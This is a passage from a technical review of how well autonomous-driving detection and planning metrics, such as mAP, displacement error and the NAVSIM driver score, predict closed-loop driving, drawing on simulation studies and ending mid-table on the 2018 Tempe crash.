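| mAP | 0.805 (0.51–0.93) | 0.903 (0.74–0.97) |
| Average displacement | 0.784 (0.47–0.92) | 0.770 (0.44–0.92) |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.742 (0.39–0.90) | 0.894 (0.72–0.96) |
| Final displacement | 0.703 (0.32–0.89) | 0.653 (0.23–0.87) |

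To get such an interval, one converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). One then computes the interval for z and converts its ends back to correlations. For mAP and the driving score, z is 1.11 and the standard error is 1/√13 = 0.28. This gives an interval of 0.57 to 1.66 for z, and 0.51 to 0.93 for the correlation.

All five metrics correlated with driving performance, and Spearman's coefficients were very similar. This is substantial evidence against the strong form of the claim that accuracy scores mislead. Across these detectors, mAP alone accounted for about 80% of the variation in collisions.

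NDS had the highest correlation in both columns, partly because of its matching rule. When Schreier and colleagues removed the terms for position, size, heading and velocity, leaving average precision with centre-distance matching, the correlation with the driving score was still 0.82.

Schreier and colleagues also tried weighting objects by the inverse of their distance, as Deng and colleagues had proposed. The correlation between mAP and collisions rose to 0.955, the highest in the study, with an interval from 0.87 to 0.98. This is some of the best evidence for any task-aware metric, and it makes sense because a car is more likely to hit nearby objects. But the same weights lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weights favour detectors that make the car drive defensively, and a defensive car completes less of its route. The collision count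 doesn't penalise that, because it is a total and not a rate per kilometre. In related work on training, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reports that fine-tuning perception to avoid safety-critical errors lowered the collision rate of end-to-end models.

The planner-based metrics did worst at predicting collisions. This is surprising because they used the same planner as the car, and the usual objection to such metrics is that the two planners differ. The likely cause is that these metrics measure displacement. A plan that stops a metre too late and one that runs a metre further to the left are equally far from the original plan, and averaging over all frames lets thousands of small deviations outweigh one failed stop. PKL compares probabilities instead of waypoints, but Schreier and colleagues cite it without testing it. Their warning against relying on planner-based metrics alone is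 fair for displacement metrics but largely does not apply to PKL and TIP.

### What sixteen detectors can settle

A correlation r is easier to interpret as the share of detector pairs that a metric ranks in the right order. If the metric and the driving score are both roughly normally distributed, the detector that does better on the metric also gets the better driving score in ½ + arcsin(r)/π of random pairs. That share is 82% for NDS, 80% for mAP and 79% for average displacement, so the three metrics are about equally reliable for choosing between two detectors.

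The data also do not establish that NDS predicts driving better than mAP. Because both metrics come from the same sixteen detectors, the right comparison is Williams's test rather than a check for overlapping intervals, and it requires the correlation between the two metrics. If NDS and mAP correlate at 0.95, the gap between 0.852 and 0.805 gives a t-value of about 1.0, below the 2.16 needed for significance. The gap would be significant only if they correlated at about 0.99. For collisions, the gap between mAP and average displacement is larger but borderline, and is significant if those two correlate above roughly 0.87.

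Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat the sixteen detectors as independent. Two versions of the same design share an architecture and half of their training. If they behave almost identically, the effective sample size is closer to eight, and the interval for the correlation between mAP and the driving score widens to 0.23–0.96.

The choice of detectors also raises the correlations. Schreier and colleagues included the half-trained versions to make sure that the models differed, which is sensible when the aim is to detect any relationship. But a leaderboard's top entries differ much less, and a narrower range of scores weakens a correlation. This effect, called range restriction, may explain why the correlation between PKL and mAP fell from 0.93 to 0.47 among the best nuScenes submissions. With the same scatter but a third of the spread in mAP, a correlation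 of 0.805 would drop to about 0.41, and the detector with the higher mAP would drive better in 64% of pairs instead of 80%.

Schreier and colleagues also departed from public benchmark practice by calculating each detector's scores from output logged while it was driving. Each detector's mAP therefore describes the frames that its own driving produced, whereas a benchmark scores every detector on the same recording. Offline scoring saves time, but that is useful only if scores from a drive the detector did not control predict its driving as well as scores from its own drive.

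### Scores from a fixed recording

Research on trajectory prediction, the step that forecasts where detected objects will go, suggests that this can make a large difference. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight predictors to a simulated car and collected 50 drives with each. They did this with two planners: RVO, which chooses a speed that avoids collisions over a short time window, and DESPOT, which plans for several possible futures. They rated the driving by a combination of safety, speed and smoothness.

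Tran and colleagues measured each predictor's error, the average distance between the forecast path and the real one, in two ways. They calculated static error from a fixed dataset recorded in the simulator, and dynamic error from the predictor's own drives. Static error was not a useful guide to driving performance. With DESPOT, predictors with larger static errors even tended to drive better, which they rejected as implausible. Dynamic error was a much better guide. Their figures imply that switching from static to dynamic error moved the correlation with driving performance from about 0 to −0.77 for RVO, and from 0.65 to −0.51 for DESPOT. A negative correlation means that smaller errors go with better driving.

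Their explanation is that acting on a forecast changes the traffic. If a car brakes early because it predicts that another will cut in, the drivers around it react, and a second later it is in a different situation than if it hadn't braked. A fixed recording contains only the situations that followed from the original driver's choices. Tran and colleagues point out that PKL has the same limitation, however well it weights the errors.

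With only eight predictors, the 95% interval for DESPOT's correlation of −0.51 runs from −0.89 to 0.30, so even the dynamic error may be a poor guide with that planner. The ego vehicle's actions should also affect detection scores less than prediction scores, because they can make a forecast wrong but can't change whether a box was right when the image was taken. Detectors have a milder problem, which is that a bad one leads the car into views that a recording of good driving doesn't contain.

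Tran and colleagues also varied how much computing time the planner had. In real time, DESPOT drove best with the crudest predictor, which takes one millisecond and assumes that everyone keeps their current speed. It scored 0.753 with that predictor, 0.637 with LaneGCN, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds, and 0.526 with a nearest-neighbour method that takes 224. With thirty times as much computing time, the three scores were 0.761, 0.742 and 0.692. Much of the slower predictors' disadvantage therefore came from delay, which accuracy scores on recordings leave out unless they penalise it, as streaming accuracy does.

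*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning (2026)* compares two predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, in closed loop on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from real drives. Forecasting 8 s ahead, Trajectron++ had the smaller average error, 4.71 m against 5.70 m, when each was judged by the best of five guesses. Yet the car drove much worse with Trajectron++, scoring 0.55 against 0.79, a gap of more than three standard errors. Ranking the predictors by average log-loss would have put HAICU first, at 1.95 against 3.29, because it gave a higher probability to what really happened. Sensible probabilities matter more than one excellent guess among five to a planner that has to allow for several futures.

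### Two planners on real streets

The detector experiment by Zhu and colleagues changes the other main limitation of the CARLA study, its single planner. It uses a 13.2 km recording of downtown driving in place of a simulated town. Of the two planners, PDM-Closed is rule-based and Diffusion Planner is learned, and both replanned every half second from wherever the vehicle had got to. These are the shares of drives with a collision that was the ego vehicle's fault, with the detectors in order of mAP:

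| Objects given to the planner | Vehicle mAP | Collisions, PDM-Closed | Collisions, Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| Position-embedding detector, adapted | 0.450 | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Anchor-sampling detector, adapted | 0.446 | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Driving-stack detector, adapted | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |
| Anchor-sampling detector, released | 0.346 | 17.0% | 31.0% |
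| Driving-stack detector, released | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Position-embedding detector, released | 0.029 | 25.8% | 38.3% |

The pattern with PDM-Closed resembles the one in CARLA. The Pearson correlation between mAP and the share of successful drives is 0.95 across all six versions, but 0.02 among the four with an mAP above 0.3. The adapted driving-stack detector had the highest share of successful drives but only the third-highest mAP.

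With Diffusion Planner, the correlation between detection score and driving success comes almost entirely from one very bad detector, the released position-embedding detector. The correlation is 0.80 over all six versions and 0.09 without that one. Doubling the driving-stack detector's mAP did not noticeably change success. Giving the planner the true objects gave no better result, so more accurate detection could not have helped. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this planner's success is "bounded by the planner itself".

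Four or five detectors are too few to establish that mAP is useless near the top, and results across all sixteen don't establish that it works there. The differences among the better detectors may also be noise. The drives last 16 s and start one second apart, so neighbouring drives share most of their traffic and there are far fewer independent tests than drives.

mAP and driving success might also diverge here for ordinary reasons. The planner receives only boxes above a fixed confidence threshold, while mAP covers the whole range of thresholds, so a detector with a slightly lower mAP can still give the planner a better set of boxes. Vehicle mAP also excludes pedestrians and speed estimates, and the adaptation changed the speed estimates. Before adaptation, the anchor-sampling detector gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 m/s when it ran at ten frames a second. Some of the improvement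 in driving may come from correcting errors like this, which mAP doesn't measure, and some of the rise in mAP may have had no effect on driving.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of detector. For every input, PDM-Closed's success rate was at least 16.9 percentage points higher than Diffusion Planner's. The success rates with the best and worst detectors differed by 11.0 points for PDM-Closed and 12.7 points for Diffusion Planner.

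### How a planner absorbs or amplifies errors

A very simple planner, the braking controller in *Check Your Blind Spots*, shows how the same detection error can have no effect in one scene and cause an emergency stop in another. The controller calculates the deceleration needed to stop short of each object in a corridor 2.4 m wide. The car keeps its speed if the largest of these values is below 1.0 m/s², decelerates if it is at least 1.0 m/s², and brakes hard if it is 3.5 m/s² or more.

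Suppose three cars in the corridor require decelerations of 0.6, 1.8 and 2.9 m/s². The controller responds only to the largest, so it would decelerate in the same way if the detector missed the first two cars, or if it misplaced the third so that its required deceleration rose to 3.4. At 3.5, the controller brakes hard. Detection errors therefore have no effect on the drive if the largest required deceleration stays within the same band, but a tiny error can change the braking sharply if it moves that value across a threshold.

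Most errors fall inside the band. When Pham Cong and Luong compared low- and high-resolution detection with a controller of this kind, the higher resolution changed the braking outcome on only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames. On frames where both perception quality and the decision changed, one improved while the other got worse 25% to 51% of the time, depending on which of four perception measures they used. At the upper end, a change in the perception score does not help predict whether the decision on that frame will improve.

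The same difference between amount and relevance appears in closed-loop simulation. *Check Your Blind Spots* compares image resolutions on 155 braking routes in CARLA, each driven three times. Tripling image width from 320 to 960 pixels reduced missed braking episodes from 0.44 to 0.33 per drive but barely changed needless hard braking, which went from 4.25 to 3.97. Using the higher resolution only on the regions that mattered to the controller's decision reduced missed braking episodes to 0.28 and needless hard braking to 3.07.

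Learned planners have no explicit thresholds, but they can adapt to a particular detector's output. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) trained a separate copy of a planner on the output of each of three camera detectors. The planned paths collided with another object in 3.40%, 3.20% and 3.40% of nuScenes scenes. These rates are too similar to favor any of the detectors, at least when the planner has been trained on that detector's output.

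To find errors that would make the planner fail, they then trained a generative model to imitate each detector's mistakes, including duplicate and phantom objects, and searched the model's plausible outputs for the set of mistakes that brought the planned path closest to another road user. With the model that imitated BEVFormer, the collision rate rose from 3.36% to 6.20%. Some of these mistakes made the car accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic. For another detector, DETR3D, the harmful errors were no larger than its ordinary ones, so a score that averages the size of errors would not have separated them from harmless ones.

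The search shows what can go wrong, but not how often. The evaluation was open-loop, so the car could not correct a bad plan half a second later. Random noise does much less damage. *Towards learning-based planning (2024)*, which presents the nuPlan benchmark, describes a closed-loop test in which the simulator disturbed the size, position and heading of detected vehicles by realistic amounts. A learned planner's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. A copy trained on disturbed data fell less, from 0.60 to 0.59, but scored lower both with and without the disturbance. The test did not include missed or phantom objects, which are the errors a planner is least able to compensate for.

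How long an error lasts and how the planner responds also matter. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems (2024)* describes a simulated crash between Apollo, an open-source driving system, and a pedestrian. Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames over the four seconds before the crash, and consistently only in the last half second. According to its documentation, the planner accounts for a pedestrian in its trajectory if the pedestrian is detected more than 15 m away. By the time detection was reliable, it was too late to stop. The paper attributes the crash to perception and planning together. In a benchmark with thousands of pedestrians, detecting one of them in only half of the frames would barely change the score.

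Distant objects can also matter, depending on the planner's task. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture (2024)* examines the top entry in a CARLA driving competition. When its developers gave the planner ground-truth objects but removed everything more than 32 m away, collisions with vehicles rose and the driving score fell. This planner moves into the oncoming lane to get around obstructions, so it needs information about distant traffic. A metric that weights errors by inverse distance would give those cars very little weight. The weights that predicted collisions well with PlanT could therefore be wrong for a planner that overtakes. The developers also found that adding rules made their planner more dependent on accurate perception, to the point where one error could stop the car.

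### The same perception with different planners

A detection score can predict driving only if the choice of planner doesn't matter too much. Look (2026) tested this in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* by holding perception fixed and changing the planner. The perception came from UniAD, which outputs objects, forecasts and road areas before it plans. Look replaced only the final planner with each of sixteen textbook methods and ran each one on 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds other cars.

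The perception model was identical throughout, yet the average driving score ranged from 26.2 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. The largest gain came with stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner hit in 13. Over all scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car 182 times. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those cases, so perception can't have made those crashes unavoidable. The other 151 are ambiguous, because an even better planner might have avoided some of them.

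Testing planners with perfect perception doesn't show which ones will drive well despite perception errors. Look also ran the sixteen planners on nuPlan with true objects and a detailed map. Their scores on nuPlan's standard test without reactive traffic barely correlate with their HUGSIM scores (Spearman's coefficient is 0.09), and the best planner on HUGSIM came tenth on nuPlan. The tests also differ in other ways, since HUGSIM provides no map and includes cars that steer at the ego vehicle. Even so, an engineer who tuned a planner on true objects and a detector on mAP would have little assurance that the two would work well together.

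Many collisions involve objects that the system did detect. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving (2025)* sorts the collisions in end-to-end planners' outputs on nuScenes by whether the model had detected the object. Between 71% and 85% were with detected objects and 11% to 21% with undetected ones. An object counts as detected if the model placed a box within 2 m of its true centre, so some of these collisions may still be perception errors in which the object's position was too imprecise to avoid it. Even so, eliminating missed detections would directly address at most about a fifth of the collisions.

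*Perceives but Doesn't Brake (2026)* studies this failure in driving models that combine vision with language-based reasoning. In matched CARLA scenes, with and without an obstacle, the planned path ran into the obstacle in 58% of cases at familiar sites and 65% at new ones. The problem was worse in closed loop, where the model could replan repeatedly as it approached a stationary vehicle.

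## Open-loop planning scores in end-to-end driving systems

Researchers often judge end-to-end driving systems by running them on recorded drives and scoring the trajectory they plan for the next few seconds. They do this because a trajectory score should expose a planner that steers into an obstacle it has detected, which a detection score does not penalize, and because it works for systems that output no boxes. The trajectory score covers planning faults as well as perception faults, but the evaluation is still open-loop.

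### Distance from the human driver's path

The oldest planning score is displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. On nuScenes, researchers usually report the straight-line distance (L2 error) at 1, 2 and 3 s into the plan. A comparison in *DriveMamba* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists errors of 1.33, 2.11 and 2.90 m for ST-P3, an early end-to-end planner.

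Like mAP, displacement error does not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. Suppose the human driver stopped 2 m behind a stationary van. A plan that stops 2.5 m earlier and one that stops 2.5 m later have the same final displacement error, but the second hits the van. A plan that changes lanes to pass the van might be better than either, though it would probably have the largest error.

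Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive, but that choosing the validation data and offline metric carefully makes the correlation with driving quality significantly stronger. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that plain displacement error had no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving. In that year's nuPlan challenge, the method that ranked first in open loop drove poorly in closed loop.

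Zhai and colleagues (2023) and Zhiqi Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a planner can score well on nuScenes with little more than the car's own motion as input. A small network matched the best published displacement errors when given the car's speed and acceleration but no information about the road or other vehicles.

If a car is accelerating gently at 0.5 m/s², a prediction that it will keep its current speed is wrong by only ½ × 0.5 × 3² = 2.25 m after 3 s, and knowing the acceleration removes most of that error. The recorded acceleration also reveals what the driver has decided to do. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on human driving for *Beyond the Benchmark*, it learned to slow down when its acceleration input showed that the driver had already started to brake, rather than in response to the scene. That cue is missing in closed loop, where no human brakes first. Consistent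 with this, *Driving on Memory* (2026) finds that the gap between a camera-based planner and two planners without cameras grows substantially in closed loop, where the recorded speed and acceleration are available only for the first plan.

Wang and colleagues compared displacement error with closed-loop results for seven planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. UniAD had the smallest error (0.73 m) but the second-lowest driving score (37.7). Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the highest driving score (65.9). The paper reports a Spearman correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the seven pairs it lists give −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, and with seven planners neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

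Training can raise a planner's open-loop error while lowering its collision rate. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes training a planner called SparseDrive on generated near-crash scenes. Its displacement error on recordings rose, but its collision rate in simulated crash scenarios fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. Better perception can't explain much of this. Before the extra training, the same enlarged model collided in 57.0% of runs, and its recall of the object on a collision course was already 93.5%, compared with 96.7% afterward. UniAD's open-loop results improved greatly, but its collision rate barely changed (66.7% to 65.2%).

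Displacement error has some use. According to Wang and colleagues, research at Waymo found that within one family of models, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular pattern as data and computing power increase. The relationship broke down between different architectures, which leaderboards need to compare.

### Collisions that never happened

Many nuScenes papers also report a collision rate, the share of planned positions at which the car would overlap a labelled object. This seems to measure harm more directly, but many of the papers used code that produced false collisions.

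Zhai and colleagues traced some false collisions to the grid on which the common code drew the scene, whose cells were half a metre wide. If the ego vehicle's side is 1.05 m from the centre of its path and a parked car begins at 1.40 m, both edges fall in the cell from 1.0 to 1.5 m, so the code reports a collision despite the 35 cm gap. Even the human driver's recorded path could be counted as a collision. The code also kept the car's outline pointing in its original direction during a turn. After a right-angle turn, the outline of a 4 m car would lie sideways across a 3.5 m lane and overlap anything right beside the lane.

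A few such errors can reorder a leaderboard because the collision rates are so low. Su and colleagues report 0.71% for ST-P3 and 0.13% for the smallest version of their own planner. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames, so 0.13% is about eight frames.

A finer grid and a rotating outline correct the geometry of the collision check, but the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths regardless of what the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle plans to brake harder than the human driver did, the recorded car behind drives through it. A benchmark therefore also needs a rule for which collisions are the ego vehicle's fault.

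### The NAVSIM driver score

*NAVSIM*, a benchmark that Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant as a middle ground between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. *DriveDPO* (2025) explains that the planner receives up to 1.5 s of recorded sensor data and plans eight waypoints over the next 4 s. A simulated controller then drives a simple model of the car along this plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner receives no new sensor data during the simulation. The test set has about 12,000 such samples.

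The benchmark scores the simulated motion with the predictive driver model score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C)/12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 without an at-fault collision, 0.5 for one with a static object, and 0 for one with another road user.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road surface and 0 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1 and compares the car's progress with that of a rule-based reference planner.
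- TTC (time to collision) is 1 unless the car comes too close to a collision.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and similar quantities stay within set limits.

A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. If the car clips a parked van, the score halves to 0.46, and if it leaves the road, the score is 0. A car that stays put when it could have driven on still scores 7/12 = 0.58 if it is safe to stay there.

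The PDMS formula gives no credit for resembling the human driver, so a sensible overtaking manoeuvre no longer loses points. It also distinguishes planners that sense their surroundings from those that don't. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group behind *Beyond the Benchmark*, reports a PDMS of 0.66 for a network given only the car's own motion and 0.84 for TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar.

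An extended version, EPDMS, adds driving direction and traffic lights to the factors that multiply the weighted average. The average still gives progress and time to collision weights of 5 each, and it gives lane keeping and two measures of comfort weights of 2 each. EPDMS also does not penalize a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke.

Wang and colleagues paired published PDMS results with closed-loop driving scores on Bench2Drive for eight planners. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

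| Planner | PDMS | No at-fault collision | Progress | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

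Spearman's coefficient is 0.90, a much stronger correlation than for displacement error. This is more impressive because the two benchmarks use different images, routes and traffic. Among the top five planners, the coefficient is only 0.6. Detectors show a similar pattern, and in both cases the narrower range of scores may explain it.

SafeDrive is the most clearly misranked planner. Its collision score is the best of the eight, but four planners drive better in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which Bench2Drive can penalize when a planner drives too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their account, the version of the driving score used in this comparison omits that penalty. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in CARLA.

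Across the eight planners, progress predicts the closed-loop driving score better than the collision term does (0.83 against 0.45). But the collision terms all lie within 1.7 points of each other, which is too little variation to predict much, and the driving score depends heavily on how much of the route the car completes. The result is therefore no reason to care less about collisions.

A combined score also hides the trade-offs behind it. In *RefineDrive* (2026), two ways of training the same model result in PDMS values of 91.7 and 91.6. The first scores 0.5 to 1.2 points higher on the three safety terms and the second scores 1.8 points higher on progress, so someone concerned about injuries would not consider them equal.

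### Pseudo-simulation

NAVSIM scores only one plan per scene, so it doesn't test whether the planner can recover from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage without building a full simulator. Before the evaluation, the method reconstructs each recorded scene in 3D and renders the camera views from other states the car might reach, with different positions, headings and speeds.

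The planner first plans from the original frame. It then plans again from the rendered views, and the views closest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most. If the first plan drifts towards the kerb, the second stage mainly measures what the planner does when it is near the kerb. Because all the views are rendered before the test, every planner can use the same set.

Cao and colleagues report that the new score explains 80% of the variance in closed-loop results (a correlation of 0.89), against 70% (0.84) for the best earlier open-loop score. Under the same assumptions as for the detectors, the new score would rank 85% of random pairs of planners correctly, a modest gain over 82% for the earlier score. Small errors also have little chance to build up over the new score's two stages, whereas a planner in a moving car replans every fraction of a second.

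### When the score becomes the training target

Developers have used these scores to compare finished planners, and now also use them for training, usually with reinforcement learning. The planner proposes several trajectories, and training makes those with high scores more likely. A score that ranks ordinary planners fairly well may then become unreliable, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves driving.

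Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Benchmark*, alongside their detector experiments. They took a released front-camera planner, fine-tuned it to imitate human driving downtown, and trained it further on an extended NAVSIM score with added traffic rules. For the closed-loop test, a generative video model produced the camera images and the planner replanned every 0.53 s.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions | Stalls |
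|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then score of the planned trajectory | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then score of the executed motion | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| The same, with a reward for human-like speed changes | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Training on the trajectory score produced the best open-loop result and the worst closed-loop one. The likely cause is a small bias toward higher speeds. Zhu and colleagues held the camera images fixed, varied the input speed, and measured how much the planned speed in the first segment exceeded it. The difference was 0.18 m/s for the released planner, 0.64 m/s after imitation and 0.70 m/s after training on the trajectory score.

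In an open-loop test, an extra 0.70 m/s at the start of a plan hardly affects the score, since the rest of the plan can make up for it. When Zhu and colleagues made the first segment of human trajectories 1 m/s faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. But in closed loop, the car executes only that first segment before it plans again. The new plan starts from the higher speed and adds another 0.70 m/s. If nothing counteracts the bias, seven replans in a 4-second event add 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h.

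The fourth row of the table is the best evidence for this account. It uses the same scoring terms as the third row but applies them to the motion produced by executing the first segment of each successive plan. Success rose to 94.4% even though the open-loop score fell. The fault therefore lay less in the formula than in scoring a full plan that the car would never finish. The speed bias doesn't explain everything, however. Imitation had already raised it to 0.64 m/s, and a further 0.06 m/s seems too little to raise collisions from 7.8% to 12.2%.

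The closed-loop test had only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the released planner had failed on them in open loop. The fall from 84.4% to 78.1% is about six events and could be chance. The 17-point gap between the third row and the last is much harder to attribute to chance. Skipping imitation and training the released planner directly on the trajectory score cut success from 82.2% to 62.6% and raised collisions from 4.4% to 24.8%, changes that are also much harder to attribute to chance.

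Training on an open-loop score does not always make driving worse. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure on NAVSIM itself with 180 events, training on the trajectory score after imitation raised the open-loop score from 0.862 to 0.880 and success from 88.3% to 89.6%, and reduced collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%.

### Where the score is blind

*When the Score Becomes the Target* examines which changes in driving leave PDMS unchanged. The formula omits some behaviour, such as whether the car follows the direction of traffic. The researchers compared 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical on every scored property, except that one in each pair went against traffic for an average of 8.8 m. The mean difference in PDMS was 0.00002. Planners trained on the score do become more likely to drive against traffic. Reinforcement learning raised the PDMS of ReCogDrive-2B from 0.863 to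 0.905, while its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967.

Other behaviour affects the score only beyond a threshold. The comfort term failed in just 0.14% of the plans tested, so it almost never distinguishes one plan from another. The simulated controller hides further differences by smoothing each plan before scoring. After reinforcement learning, the planner Qwen-Drive produced plans with peak accelerations averaging 1.65 m/s², but the simulated car's peaks averaged 0.28 m/s². Smoothing the wobbly plans of another planner, DiffusionDriveV2, removed at least 70% of their changes in heading but changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01.

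To find out whether the hidden differences matter, the researchers let five planners drive for 4 s in a photorealistic simulator, replanning every half second. In one condition, the controller and car model from NAVSIM followed each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to the position it had planned. These are the mean PDMS values before and after optimisation:

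| Planner | With controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

For three of the five, changing how the simulator executed the plans turned a large gain into a large loss. Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 of 288 scenes under playback, up from 26 before reinforcement learning. An earlier set of its playback drives shows a failure much like the speed bias. Most of the individual plans included slowing down, but in 196 of 287 scenes, all seven revisions set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. This happened in only one scene before reinforcement learning.

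The experiment shows that an optimised planner's gains can depend on a controller that happens to compensate for its faults, and a developer who fits the planner to a different car may have a different controller. It doesn't show that optimised planners drive worse on the road. All five planners improved with the controller, and playback is the less realistic condition because a real car can't jump to each planned position.

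Some methods have also succeeded in closed-loop tests. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes a planner that learns to predict each term of a rule-based driving score and picks the trajectory with the highest total. This planner had the best closed-loop result of the eight that Wang and colleagues compared. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the share of drives that left the road from 24% to 12% in a different closed-loop simulator, although progress fell from 54% to 48%.

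Pseudo-simulation was less misleading than PDMS for these four planners. After reinforcement learning, its two-stage score rose clearly only for NoRD, from 0.178 to 0.257, and NoRD was the only planner whose improvement held under both execution methods and so did not depend on the controller. The score showed no clear change for ReCogDrive-2B (0.278 to 0.270), ReCogDrive-8B (0.263 to 0.255) or Qwen-Drive (0.303 to 0.306).

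### Longer drives and harder events

In both papers by Zhu and colleagues, the closed-loop tests with simulated camera images last 4 s, no longer than a single NAVSIM plan. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran NAVSIM-trained planners for up to 16 s. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores dropped sharply once the drive lasted longer than the planning horizon.

DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, has a higher PDMS than the original (0.909 against 0.881) but a much lower driving score in BridgeSim (31.9 against 45.3), where traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. Most of the difference came from getting stuck or going astray before finishing the route, rather than from hitting people. Route completion was 45.9% for DiffusionDriveV2 and 59.9% for DiffusionDrive, while their collision terms were close, at 94.6 and 95.4.

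Zhao and colleagues distinguish two causes, as *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) did earlier. The simulator's images differ from the real ones used in training, and the training objective rewards complete plans although the car executes only the start of each. They consider the second cause more fundamental.

Their remedy doesn't require retraining the planner. It converts the internal features of simulated images into a form closer to those the planner was trained on, chooses among the planner's candidate trajectories using a better estimate of near-term value, and keeps the old plan unless a new one is clearly better. DiffusionDriveV2's score rose to 54.0 and DiffusionDrive's to 62.7. Both planners were evidently capable of better driving than their chosen plans produced, but some of the gain may have come from the image correction.

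NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark by Bao, Ruan and colleagues, recreates 280 safety-relevant events of 28 kinds from real driving logs in photorealistic simulation. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), each event starts with 2 s of replayed driving, and the planner then drives until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Zhu and colleagues cite the benchmark for the findings that open-loop gains do not reliably carry over to closed-loop safety and that reinforcement learning on an open-loop score can trade safety margin for progress.

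*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive, which has a PDMS of about 0.87 on NAVSIM, succeeded in only 29.4% of NavSafe-∞ events. Because these events were selected for danger, the low success rate does not prove that PDMS misranks planners, but it does show that a high PDMS guarantees little in an emergency. The paper also tests a method that picks better trajectories after learning only from open-loop quality, which raised success on NavSafe-∞ to 31.1%. In a second simulator, the method increased progress and reduced the share of drives that left the road, but collisions rose slightly.

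## What crashes, recalls and road data show

Evidence about harm on real roads comes from accident investigations, recall filings and crash counts, which were not collected to test perception scores. But for two crashes with pedestrians, investigators published second-by-second records from the car, which make it possible to work out how a benchmark would have scored the same moments.

### The Tempe crash

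On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The final column below, calculated from the recorded speeds, shows the constant braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, assuming no reaction time.

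| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed |
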